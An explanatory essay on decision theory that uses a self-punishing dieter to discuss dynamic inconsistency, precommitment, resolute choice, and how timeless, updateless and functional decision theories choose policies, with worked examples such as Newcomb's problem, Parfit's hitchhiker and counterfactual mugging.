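# Timeless decision theory and self-undermining policies: when enforcing a commitment destroys the information it needs

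## Plans, policies and preferences that change over time

Suppose a person on a diet resolves to punish herself for every biscuit she eats between meals by skipping dessert the next evening. For the first fortnight she catches most of her slips and skips dessert as planned. After that she catches fewer. A broken biscuit does not seem to count, she forgets the one she ate while cooking, and by the end of the second month she punishes almost nothing, although she eats about as many biscuits as at the start. The rule could work only if she noticed her slips, but the punishment gave her a reason not to notice them. Should she have adopted the rule? And how should anyone who chooses rules for herself allow for the chance that enforcing a rule will gradually destroy the information that enforcement needs?

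These questions belong to decision theory, the study of how a reasoner with given beliefs and aims should choose. They are hardest for theories, such as timeless decision theory and its successors, in which a reasoner chooses a rule for a whole class of situations instead of a single act. They build on older questions about how to value an act, how a plan differs from the acts that make it up, and why people predictably abandon plans they had good reason to make.

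### Acts, plans and policies

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the chooser values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can set her utility at 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff. If she would be exactly as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

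The probabilities have to allow for what the chooser does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and equally wasted if he is going to fail, and concludes that he should not study. He has left out the fact that studying makes a pass more likely. The general formula is therefore

EU(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S if A) × U(A and S),

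where A is the act and the states are the different ways the world might be.

An act is something done at a single moment, such as eating this biscuit. A plan is a series of acts laid out in advance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the reasoner might make. The dieter's policy is to skip dessert tomorrow if she observes a slip and to have dessert as usual if she doesn't. The policy depends only on what she observes, so if she eats a biscuit without noticing, she still follows it by having dessert.

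### Newcomb's problem

The meaning of "P(S if A)" in the formula is disputed, as Robert Nozick showed in 1969 with a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all of this.

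| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist calculates the expected utility of each option given that she chooses it, so she treats her choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and a dollar is worth one unit of utility, taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs she would do so for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

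A causal decision theorist considers only what her act can influence. The forecast has already been made, so the probability q that the million is in the box is the same whatever she does now. Taking one box is worth q × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000 more, so she takes both.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that even a one-boxer who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also agree that someone who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because a disposition formed early enough influences the forecast, while maintaining that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. On this view, a person can know in advance that the disposition they should form will lead them to choose irrationally.

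The two camps agree that a rational person chooses whatever is best at the time of decision. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, calls this being "present-directed" and considers it a mistake. Timeless decision theory departs from both camps in another way. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, an Alignment Forum article, the reasoner decides as though she were choosing the output of her own decision procedure, on which the forecast also depends.

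### A preference that reverses

Reliable predictors are rare, but plans and acts also diverge without one, simply because time passes. Dynamic inconsistency occurs when an agent's later self predictably prefers to depart from the plan its earlier self judged best, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, the present value of a future reward is its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. This is the rule in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, where the weight on a delayed reward is 1/(1 + a × delay), with a equal to 1. A person can have 50 at a certain moment, or 100 a day and a half later.

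| Time until the 50 is due | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/12.5 = 8 |
| Half a day | 50/1.5 ≈ 33.3 | 100/3 ≈ 33.3 |
| None | 50/1 = 50 | 100/2.5 = 40 |

Ten days before the 50 is due, she plans to wait for the 100. Half a day before it is due, she values the two equally, and from then on she prefers the 50. She has learned nothing new and her formula has not changed. Her preference changes because the extra day and a half reduces the value of the 100 by only 12 per cent when the 50 is ten days away, but by 60 per cent when the 50 is available immediately.

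The hyperbola comes from experiments on animals. Ainslie, the psychiatrist who did much of this work, reports that birds pecked at rates inversely proportional to the delay between the effective peck and the reward, and that the value of a single delayed reward followed the same pattern. Animals also switch from the larger reward to the smaller as both draw near. Human choices fit the curve less neatly, but people switch too. Gul and Pesendorfer cite experiments by Kirby and Herrnstein in which subjects preferred the earlier reward when it was immediate and the later one when both were in the future. Gul and Pesendorfer doubt that this shows inconsistent preferences, and offer a model of self-control that explains the same choices with consistent ones. The exact curve matters little for the argument here, because any discount rate that falls as the delay grows can produce a reversal.

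Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that discounting the future at a constant rate cannot make a person's plans inconsistent over time. He began by separating two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. I may value champagne next September 26 more because that is my birthday, or less because September is a long way off. Only the weight based on distance changes as the day approaches, so only that kind of weight can create inconsistency.

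Strotz then imagined someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. Under her best plan, a little more consumption would add the same discounted utility on every date. If she plans again later, the new plan agrees with the old one only if any two future dates still have the same weight relative to each other. For this to hold whenever she replans, each further day of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor k. A reward t days away then has weight k to the power t, which is exponential discounting. In Strotz's example, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so the plan made in 1957 agrees with the one made in 1956.

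For the 50 and the 100, the ratio of the larger reward's value to the smaller's is 2 × k^1.5, which does not depend on how many days remain. An exponential discounter can be very impatient, but waiting alone never changes which reward she prefers. She always prefers the 50 if k is 0.6 and the 100 if k is 0.9, with the switch at about 0.63.

Strotz thought it was irrational to keep following a plan because it was once the best if it no longer is, so he did not consider a person foolish for reversing. But he thought a rational person would foresee the conflict.

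### Binding, forecasting and resolving

The traditional example is Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens and knows that their song will make him want to stay. He would most like to listen unbound and then sail home. A naive Ulysses assumes he can, sets off without ropes, and never leaves the island.

The wiser Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz called such measures precommitment and found them in ordinary life, in insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and in his own choice to draw his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The hyperbolic discounter of the last example would also pay to precommit. Ten days ahead, she would pay up to about 3.5 immediately to make sure she gets the 100 instead of the 50.

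Strotz's term covers both ropes, which remove an option, and penalties, which leave it open but punish anyone who takes it. A penalty works only if somebody detects the misbehaviour and enforces the penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a retirement scheme that takes a portion of each month's pay, requires a month's notice to leave and charges for early withdrawal. In that scheme, the administrators detect the misbehaviour. The dieter has also set herself a penalty, but she is the only person who can detect the offence.

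Outside devices have other limits. Strotz thought people used them less than one might expect because tastes and opportunities are uncertain, and flexibility is valuable too. A suitable device may also be hard to find. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, adds that a procrastinator who would benefit from one may well put off arranging it.

Someone who cannot bind herself can still plan around what she will do. Strotz called this consistent planning, and philosophers now call it sophisticated choice. The sophisticated chooser starts from the last decision, works out what she will want then, rules out every plan she would not follow through on, and picks the best of what remains. Ulysses reasons this way when he has himself tied to the mast. Without a lock, the person choosing between the 50 and the 100 concludes that she will take the 50, and makes no arrangements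 that depend on the 100.

The method is safe, but it can mean giving up a better outcome. Ulysses reaches home humiliated, although he judged that the best course was to sail past freely. The method also requires people to forecast their own conduct accurately, and they forecast largely from memory, so a dieter who has stopped noticing her slips will rule out too few plans.

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, the best-known defenders of resolute choice, hold that a rational person can adopt the plan that is best at the outset and then carry it out without restraints or penalties. Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when one believes that it conflicts with the preferences that go with one's current perspective. If people can do this, they save the money they would have spent on binding themselves to their plans.

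The idea's scope is disputed. Some defenders developed it for people whose attitudes to risk depart from expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of that work, the idea does not help Ulysses at all, because the Sirens' song changes what he wants. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of planning, applies a form of it to temptation. His rational planner asks how she will see matters when the plan is over. Someone who keeps adjusting a savings plan to allow one more small indulgence will regret where she ends up, which gives her a reason not to start.

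### Can a rational person choose against her preferences?

The main objection to resolute choice concerns the moment when the chooser's preference conflicts with her plan. If she prefers, all things considered, to take the 50, it is unclear what it would mean for her to choose the 100. If she cares about keeping her resolutions, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, so she prefers the 100 after all and needs no special resolve. If she is no longer free to take the 50, something has bound her and she faces no choice. Andreou states the dilemma for commitment in general, which seems redundant when a person prefers what she committed to and irrational when she does not.

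The objection rests on a view about what rationality can govern, which Doody (2019) sets out without endorsing in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*. On this view, rationality concerns only how a person's beliefs, aims and acts fit together at one time, and last week's plan has no more authority over her than any other fact about last week. One argument for it is that advice is useful only if the person can follow it from her current perspective. Someone who has forgotten yesterday's plans may be unable to use the advice "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday", but she can always use "follow through on the plans you now believe you made". Likewise, a rule about what to do after a lapse can guide the dieter only through her beliefs about which lapses she has had.

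In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez similarly argues that once decision theory allows for resolve, using it to assess whether people are rational conflicts with using it to guide what they do.

Andreou surveys the replies, and her use of the word "preference" already resolves part of the objection. She takes preferences to be comparative evaluations. A choice may reveal them, but it may also come from habit or from following through on an earlier plan without deliberating. So a person can rate the biscuit above no biscuit and still leave it in the tin, though whether they can do so rationally is still open.

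Some philosophers defend her by appealing to non-reconsideration. Because she had good reasons for her resolution, it may be rational for her not to reopen the question, and as long as she doesn't, she does not act on her new preference. This defense seems right, but it offers little to someone who has already begun to deliberate.

Gauthier and McClennen base their argument on how well whole ways of deliberating serve a person. Their favourite example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing. A person who always picks the best available act knows she won't drink, so she cannot form the intention and doesn't get the million.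 A resolute person forms the intention, receives the money and then drinks the toxin. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that always choosing the act that serves a person best is not the way of deliberating that serves her best, and that rationality means following the better way of deliberating. Many philosophers find it absurd to drink a toxin for money already in the bank, and count the result against the theory.

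Andreou suspects that the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating is too simple. One can assess either as a whole or moment by moment, and she argues that the verdicts will not conflict as long as one assesses both in the same way. The disagreement is then about which kind of assessment should count. Greene's answer is to follow the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, looks for a middle course. Unlike a sophisticated chooser, his "wise" chooser does not assume that she must judge a later decision in isolation from what came before it.

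Bratman has since moved somewhat closer to his critics. In later work he suggests that when it is rational to keep to a plan against one's present preferences, there is also rational pressure to change those preferences, so a resolute person need not end up acting against them.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman deny that resolve is central to resisting temptation. They describe someone who breaks off from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never prevents her from finishing the memo, but enough of them will. She can rationally pass up what would be best at the moment often enough to get the memo done, without having planned to stop at a particular minute. This is an attractive account of many temptations, and it requires less willpower than resolute choice does. But she has to keep count, and if she loses track of how long she has been browsing, she can miss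 the point at which she had to stop.

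## How timeless decision theory chooses, and where policies come in

A resolute person carries out a plan she no longer prefers, which takes effort and seems irrational to many philosophers. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, thinks it better to choose by a method that never requires resolve. Someone using such a method would still prefer her plan when the time came to carry it out.

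Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) did not select policies in its first written version. Wei Dai added that step in 2009 with updateless decision theory (UDT), which he proposed on the forum LessWrong in response to Yudkowsky's early writing. The difference matters whenever the reasoner learns something before she acts.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky explains TDT with a version of Newcomb's problem in which we know how the predictor works. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, so others can copy him exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies him and runs the copy through the experiment. If the copy takes only the opaque box, the predictor puts a million dollars in Andy's opaque box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m.

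A causal graph has a node for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In an ordinary graph of this case, arrows run from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to both his choice and the copy's, and from the copy's choice to the contents of the box. No arrow runs from Andy's own choice to the box. To work out what would happen if Andy took one box, a causal decision theorist cuts the arrows leading into his choice, sets it to "one box" and recalculates only the effects of that choice. The probability that the box is full doesn't change, so the theorist advises taking both boxes.

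Yudkowsky thinks this graph leaves out the computation by which Andy decides. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are both working out 678 × 987. An observer could know exactly how both machines work and which buttons their owners pressed, and still not know the answer. If she then read 669,186 on one display, she would expect to see it on the other. She already knew everything about the machines' history, so she has learned only the result of the calculation they both carry out. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the calculation, with an arrow to each machine. He also adds a node for Andy's computation, with arrows to Andy's choice and to the copy's.

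A TDT reasoner then goes through four steps.

1. She finds the node for the computation she is running at that moment.
2. She sets its output to one of her options, such as "one box".
3. She follows the arrows to every place where that computation runs or where someone predicts it, and on to the effects.
4. She works out the expected utility, does the same for her other options, and chooses the output with the highest figure.

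If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, so the predictor fills that box and Andy gets $1,000,000. If the output is "both boxes", Andy gets $1,000, so he takes one box.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Andy thinks the predictor's reasoning matches his own with probability c, and that otherwise the contents of the box don't depend on his choice. Taking one box then gives him an expected gain of c × 1,000,000 and costs him 1,000, so he should do it if c is more than one in a thousand.

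TDT also differs from evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a gene that makes people more likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although the gum itself protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Under the simplest evidential theory, a person avoids gum because chewing it is a sign of the gene. A TDT reasoner chews it because her causal diagram has no arrow from her computation to her genes, so changing the computation's output changes only whether she gets the protection.

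Step 2 has a serious difficulty because a fixed computation has only one output. If Andy's reasoning leads to "one box", a world where it leads to "both boxes" is as impossible as one where 678 × 987 has a different answer. Yudkowsky accepts this and replies that the reasoner doesn't yet know which output is impossible. But the reasoner still needs a rule for what else would be different in each imagined world, and an obvious rule can go badly wrong.

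Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a procedure that looks for proofs of the form "if the program outputs this, the result is that". They apply it to a program that always outputs "Low", although "Medium" would earn more and "High" the most. Since the program provably never outputs "Medium", one can prove anything about what would follow if it did, including that it would win the top prize. The procedure may therefore pick "Medium" as the best option. People can draw the right graph by hand for simple puzzles, but nobody has a satisfactory general method.

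### Consistency over time and on reflection

Yudkowsky begins his case for TDT with dynamic consistency, and uses a puzzle he calls Newcomb's Soda to argue that evidential decision theory lacks it. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it receives a million dollars later. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no such reward. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among past subjects, 90 per cent of those who chose each flavour had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it.

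When she has to pick an ice cream, an evidential theorist values chocolate at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she could decide before drinking the soda, her decision would be no evidence about which soda she gets, and she would prefer vanilla by 501,000 to 500,000. She would therefore pay to commit to vanilla in advance, even though vanilla adds the same 1,000 whenever she decides on it.

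Newcomb's problem seems to raise the same difficulty for causal theorists, but they can reply that they have not changed their minds, since only an early resolution to take one box influences the forecast. Yudkowsky answers that only a difference in outcomes should count, and that people who decide to take one box at the last moment get the same million as people who resolved to do so early. Causal theorists have no reason to accept that standard, and Yudkowsky admits that he has not justified it at this stage.

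He therefore turns to reflective consistency. A reasoner is reflectively inconsistent if she wishes she had a different method of deciding. Suppose a causal theorist expects to face Newcomb's problem next week and can rewrite his decision method now. He calculates that keeping his current method will bring him $1,000 and rewriting it will bring him $1,000,000. This result is harder to explain away because the causal theorist reaches it by his own method.

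Wishing for a different method is not always a fault, however. Yudkowsky imagines a being that can read thoughts and will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Anyone would then wish to be an alphabetical chooser, but this doesn't show how to choose in general. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only when the payoffs depend on what the reasoner decides, not how she decides it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor rewards anyone who takes one box, whatever their reason.

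Soares and Fallenstein find that a causal reasoner that foresees the problem would only partly repair itself. They imagine a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with a payoff of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If the program can rewrite itself before someone copies it, it turns itself into a cooperator. If it can do so only after the copying, it declines, because rewriting itself no longer causes the other program to cooperate. A causal reasoner thus protects itself against future copies and predictions but remains vulnerable to anyone who already has a copy.

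### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a puzzle in which the reasoner learns something important before she acts. The figures used here come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

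Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so a causal theorist keeps the money. An evidential theorist keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there.

If we assume the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of traveller, the comparison looks different for someone choosing a policy in the desert.

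| Policy | Driver judges her correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges her (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on arrival | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Keep the money | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

Paying is the better policy for any accuracy above about 50.03 per cent.

It is not entirely clear whether a TDT reasoner pays. The driver's judgement depends on the reasoner's computation, much as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. But at the cash machine, she already knows that the driver took her. If she updates on that first, every world she then imagines includes the ride, and paying only loses her $1,000. If she instead lets the driver's judgement vary with her imagined output, keeping the money leads to a world where she probably died in the desert, so she pays.

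In his 2010 statement of the procedure, Yudkowsky has the agent consider different outputs of her computation, but he does not have her ignore what she has seen. He postpones the formal version, which might have settled the point. TDT as first written therefore still conditions on observations, and someone who applies it literally keeps the money. But Yudkowsky's wider aim is a method that never makes people wish they had committed themselves in advance, and that aim favours paying.

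Work on a closely related puzzle supports this reading. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser can see what is in both boxes, and the predictor puts a million dollars in the second only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) found that the newer theories lead her to leave the $1,000 because they do not condition on what she sees. A causal theorist who chose a rule in advance and followed it without updating would also leave the $1,000, even with no special node for her computation. So paying the driver in the hitchhiker's problem depends on choosing between policies rather than individual acts.

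### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

Dai's UDT makes that choice explicit. The reasoner judges her options by her prior, the beliefs she had before the observation, and asks which response she would have wanted to commit to. The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published on LessWrong in 2009.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version in which a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether you would have paid on heads, and gives you $100 if so and nothing if not. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money, paying loses you $10 and gets you nothing back. Causal and evidential decision theorists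 refuse at this point, while a UDT reasoner pays.

Paying Omega is harder to accept than paying the driver. Any traveller who pays $1,000 in the city has already had a ride that saved her life, whereas the person Omega asks for $10 knows that she has received nothing and never will. The only reason for her to pay is that she would have agreed to it before the toss, and people who think an earlier plan doesn't bind a later choice don't count that as a reason.

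Dai's original version, now known as UDT 1.0, picks an action for the situation the reasoner is in:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a)

Here π* is her policy, o is what she observes, u is utility, and E is expected value under her prior. An evidential theorist would maximise E(u | o, a) instead. A UDT 1.0 reasoner uses her observation only to find which entry in the policy she is filling in, not to revise the probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, she fills in the entry for "heads, and Omega asks". Writing "pay" there gives an expected value of 45, so she pays.

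She does not ignore evidence in general. Demski and colleagues change the example so that the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and let her watch some practice tosses. If Omega bases the prize on what she would do after seeing those particular tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias. She pays if her estimate of the probability of heads is below 10/11, so she would be indifferent after nine heads in a row and refuse after ten. But if Omega bases the prize on how likely she was to pay across every sequence she might have seen, the practice tosses make no difference and she always pays.

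The general rule comes from splitting the expected value of a choice φ into branches:

E(u | φ) = the sum, over all observations o, of P(o | φ) × E(u | φ and o)

She can update in the ordinary way if her response to one observation has almost no effect on how probable the various observations are, or on how things go after the others. Policy-level and act-level reasoning then agree. They can disagree when her response changes one of these things. The hitchhiker's response to being in the city affects the probability that she ever gets there. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to heads affects what she receives on tails. If the dieter punishes herself for each slip she notices, she can become less likely to notice the next one. Her case resembles the hitchhiker's, except that her response affects her own attention instead of the driver's decision.

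### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai soon found that UDT 1.0 can fail when a reasoner has to coordinate with herself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a game involving two buttons. You ask someone to press red or green, erase her memory of the press, tell her it is her second turn, and ask her again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. She knows the rules throughout.

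Pressing green twice is best, but a UDT 1.0 reasoner chooses one entry of her policy at a time and has to guess the other. If she thinks she will press green on the other turn with probability g, green is worth $10 × g and red is worth $5 × (1 − g), so she presses red when g is below one third. She reasons the same way on the other turn, so she can end up pressing red twice and getting $5 because she expected to press red. If the two turns looked exactly alike to her, one entry would cover both, and she would press green.

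In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π)

She now compares complete policies. Green on both turns is worth 10, red on both is worth 5, and the two mixed policies are each worth 0. She picks green on both, then looks up what that policy prescribes for her current turn. A policy's expected value reflects all the consequences of having it, including any change in what she will later observe, provided her prior represents that change correctly.

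The correction takes a lot of computation, since two possible actions and twenty possible observations already give more than a million policies to compare. Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent that chose every response in one calculation, so they prefer UDT 1.0 despite its fault.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares bring the two lines of work together in functional decision theory (FDT). The reasoner asks which output of her decision function would have the best results, as in TDT, and she does not condition on her observations, as in UDT. They set out the difference from causal decision theory in two formulas, which in simplified form are:

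Causal: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

Functional: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(output of the decision function on x = a))

V is the value of the outcome, and "do" means setting a node in the graph and recalculating the nodes downstream. In the functional formula, the observation x now identifies which output she is setting, and the probabilities are no longer conditional on it.

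In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, let q be the probability that she takes both boxes when she sees that the second one is empty. If she would leave the $1,000 when the second box is full, her expected value is 990,000 + 10 × q. If she would take both, it is 10,010 + 990 × q. Leaving the $1,000 is far better whatever q is, so she leaves it even when she can see the million.

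The formula varies one response at a time, like UDT 1.0. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares whole policies, like UDT 1.1, though none of their examples depends on it. FDT still differs from Dai's theory in how the reasoner imagines her alternatives. In FDT she intervenes on a node in a graph, as a causal theorist would, while in UDT she conditions on a statement about her own policy, which is closer to evidential reasoning.

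| Theory | What the reasoner imagines varying | Does she first condition on what she has seen? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Her physical act | Yes |
| Evidential | The news that she acts in a certain way | Yes |
| TDT, as first written | The output of her computation | Yes |
| UDT 1.0 | Her response to the present observation | No |
| UDT 1.1 | Her whole policy | No |
| FDT | The output of her decision function on the present observation, or her whole policy in the preferred version | No |

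Choosing policies and treating a decision as the output of a computation are separate ideas, and some problems require both. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost him and his victim $150 million each unless the victim pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the victim will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal theorist pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A causal theorist who chooses policies refuses, so the blackmailer doesn't release the virus.

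Suppose the victim is a program, and the blackmailer uses an old copy of its code to predict whether it will pay. A program that chooses policies by causal reasoning treats the old copy's behaviour as something it cannot affect, so it pays. It will refuse only if it also treats its decision and the copy's as outputs of the same computation.

### When a reasoner has no wish to change herself

Demski and colleagues examined whether UDT is reflectively consistent, meaning that a UDT agent would not change its own decision procedure. They knew of no published proof of this, and they offered several proofs that they describe as sketches.

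In this set-up, memory counts as part of the observation, so a dieter who has forgotten a slip has a different observation from one who remembers it. Some actions, such as a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, are self-modifying: they force other entries in the policy to take particular values. For every such action there is another that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder. Any self-modifying policy therefore has an "effective" version that an onlooker could not tell apart from it. The effective version uses the pretence and contains the forced entries from the start.

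Their first assumption, policy fairness, is that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. It excludes worlds like the one with the alphabetical boxes, where someone rewards or punishes a way of thinking. The assumption may well fail for people. If a rule frightens someone more when she has bound herself to it than when she follows it freely, two policies with identical behaviour have different effects.

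Given policy fairness, the result for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. Every self-modifying policy has an effective version that behaves the same way without self-modification, and by fairness the two are worth exactly the same. So no self-modifying policy can be better than all the others, and the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. One calculation fixes every response, so an earlier self never has to decide whether to trust a later one. In reality, an agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. They want a proof in which the earlier self cannot predict exactly what the later self will do, but trusts it anyway because of how the later self decides.

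UDT 1.0 looks more promising because the agent chooses each response while uncertain about the others. Such an agent may still have good reason to change itself into one that coordinates better, as the button case shows. The second assumption, policy coordination, rules this out. It says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as the action the agent actually takes. The button case violates this assumption because pressing green on both turns is the better policy, yet someone who expects herself to press red rates a single press of green as worse.

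The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is exactly as good as the policy itself. Coordination then implies that the action the effective version assigns to this observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. But that action is ordinary, which contradicts the supposition.

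Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this proof either, because it depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself only because they assumed it thinks well of its own decisions.

A third theorem comes closer to the intended result. It assumes that the agent knows its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not necessarily which actions that self will take. Each self-modifying action can change only one other response, so its value is that of its harmless lookalike combined with the forced response. This is at most the value of the best ordinary action now combined with the best response later. If the agent believes that its own procedure will find a response that good, it gains nothing by forcing one.

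That belief is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also consider the limit of one changed response severe. The proof requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which raises difficulties they have not resolved. All three theorems concern what the agent wants, and in each the agent then follows its policy, so they offer no assurance to someone who chooses a good rule and then fails to keep it.

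### A theory of choice or of commitment?

Some causal theorists accept the charge of inconsistency but deny that it is a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess, and also James Joyce, who took this view in a 2015 conversation. On this view, the traveller should bind herself in the desert to pay, if she can, but should keep the money if she reaches the city unbound. These judgements do not contradict each other, because they concern different acts at different times, with different effects.

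Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they would rather keep the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses, and that a theory is a poor candidate for the best one if it implies people should abandon it as soon as possible. Their reply is partly about how to use a word. It also depends on the fairness condition, because the alphabetical boxes would give a believer in any theory a reason to abandon it.

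Their practical argument seems stronger. A causal theorist does well only if she foresees the problem and can bind herself. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the advantage of FDT as being able to commit without giving anything up. The traveller who follows it pays voluntarily, so she needs no enforceable promise. The advantage grows as the other party gets better at predicting her, and disappears if nobody can predict her at all.

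The LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* uses the same observation to argue that FDT is not a theory of choice. Everyone agrees that it would be good to be bound to pay the driver and refuse blackmailers. So a person should make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever she would have wanted to commit to. From then on she will act almost exactly as an FDT reasoner would. She can still admit that handing over the $1,000 in the city is irrational, and say she does it out of loyalty to her past self.

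The post tests the idea on an example adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. You are the last person alive, and you must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a live bomb. If you take the right one, glitter will cover your home and take hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, decided what to put in the left box. It put a bomb there if it expected you to take the right box on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left it empty.

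As a policy, "take left" carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while "take right" almost certainly means having to clean. Unless death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, FDT recommends the left box, even when the bomb is visible. According to the post, Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the paper on FDT, calls this recommendation "insane".

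Calling the act a commitment makes it easier to understand, since someone might keep a terrible promise to herself as people keep terrible promises to others. But the act is no less harmful to her, and once she sees the bomb she still has to decide whether to keep the promise. The post ultimately does not accept the reframing, because one cannot justify taking the left box without taking a view on deeper questions, such as whether the other possible outcomes are in some sense real.

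Dai objected to the reframing in the comments. He did not want to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a simpler account, in which a person just does what is rational at every moment. The author replied that rationality might have two sides, one for choosing and one for commitment. Dai was willing to consider this, but not merely because it would make the theory easier to accept.

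The commitment view fits human beings better in one respect. An ideal UDT reasoner works out the best policy afresh each time and acts on it, whereas a person adopts a rule on one day and has to carry it out on another, with whatever motivation and memory she has left. The post likens making the general commitment to telling yourself in the evening that you will get up early, and treats how far anyone could keep to it as an empirical question.

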